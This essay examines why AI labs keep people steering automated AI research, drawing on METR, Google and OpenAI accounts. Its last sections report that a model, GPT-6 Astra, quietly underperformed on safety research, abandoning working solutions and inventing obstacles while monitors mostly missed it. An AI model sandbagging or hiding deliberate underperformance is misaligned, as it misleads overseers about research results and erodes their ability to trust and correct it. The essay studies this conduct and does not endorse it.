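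METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, which it revised several times during the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A lab could learn more by giving one team extra chips and another extra agents. If chips are the limit, the first team should speed up much more, and both teams' chips should rarely sit idle waiting for someone to make a decision.

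### Someone to answer for the result

A lab might keep people in charge even if AI made better decisions, because someone has to be accountable for a model that could do serious harm. Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight of AI self-improvement because of the risk of losing control.

This explains why a person approves changes before release. It doesn't explain the 88%, because a person also checks the changes that engineers delegate completely. It also doesn't explain why people design the experiments, since a manager can take responsibility for an experiment that somebody else designed.

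People can take some precautions without slowing the research, including what Drexler calls monitoring. Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that line, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

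If accountability is the main reason for human steering, we would expect labs to keep people on work where mistakes are dangerous and remove them from harmless work of similar difficulty. We would also expect labs to keep them there even after tests show that they rarely improve the AI's decisions. A lab could test this by recording how often its reviewers change those decisions.

### Procedures built for slower work

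Google's engineers give a more ordinary reason for delays. One told 404 Media that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code and that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, build times and human review. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes a popular joke in which the person submitting a massive AI-written change is Barbie and the reviewers are Oppenheimer. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, also says the work has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

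Google may therefore have agents that could do more than its procedures allow. But slow tests would delay an AI coordinator too, so people cause only part of this bottleneck. These accounts are about Google in general, and DeepMind may work differently.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Firms that could change how they write code this quickly will probably not keep a wasteful approval step for many years, though a testing system that thousands of engineers depend on is harder to replace than a code editor.

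A good experiment would change a team's procedures but keep the same model. If the team had faster tests and clearer rules for delegation, and handed over far more work without more failures, then old habits had kept people steering the work. OpenAI's results with Symphony point in this direction for routine coding, but not for ambiguous problems, which its engineers kept for themselves.

### A model that quietly did worse

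OpenAI has since found a reason to keep checking work that AI seems able to do. In November 2026, it reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research.

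The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A coordinator can respond to a refusal by changing the task or reassigning it, but poor work that looks like honest failure misleads the coordinator about the research.

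Suppose a lab has two equally promising projects, one on safety and one on capabilities, and chooses between them by how well its agents do in a trial. The agents complete 16 of 100 items on the capabilities project and 10 of 100 on the safety project. A coordinator who trusts those results will move chips to capabilities, even though the projects are equally promising.

The difference is also hard to notice in a small sample. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, with independent items, a lab needs about

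n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.06² ≈ 490

items under each description. A reviewer who reads a few finished tasks will see some failures, as with any difficult research, and have no way to tell that there should have been fewer.

OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour, while its staff noticed that something was wrong. This supports human checks, but having a person approve each result wouldn't have been enough. Measuring the gap took a controlled comparison, which an AI could also run. However, an AI coordinator based on GPT-6 Astra might share its workers' doubts, much as Anthropic's shop manager shared the shopkeeper's weakness for sad stories. A different model might not, and if it caught these losses as reliably as people do, the case for human checks would be weaker.

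A lab can't count on the next model to be free of the problem. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, but in GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.
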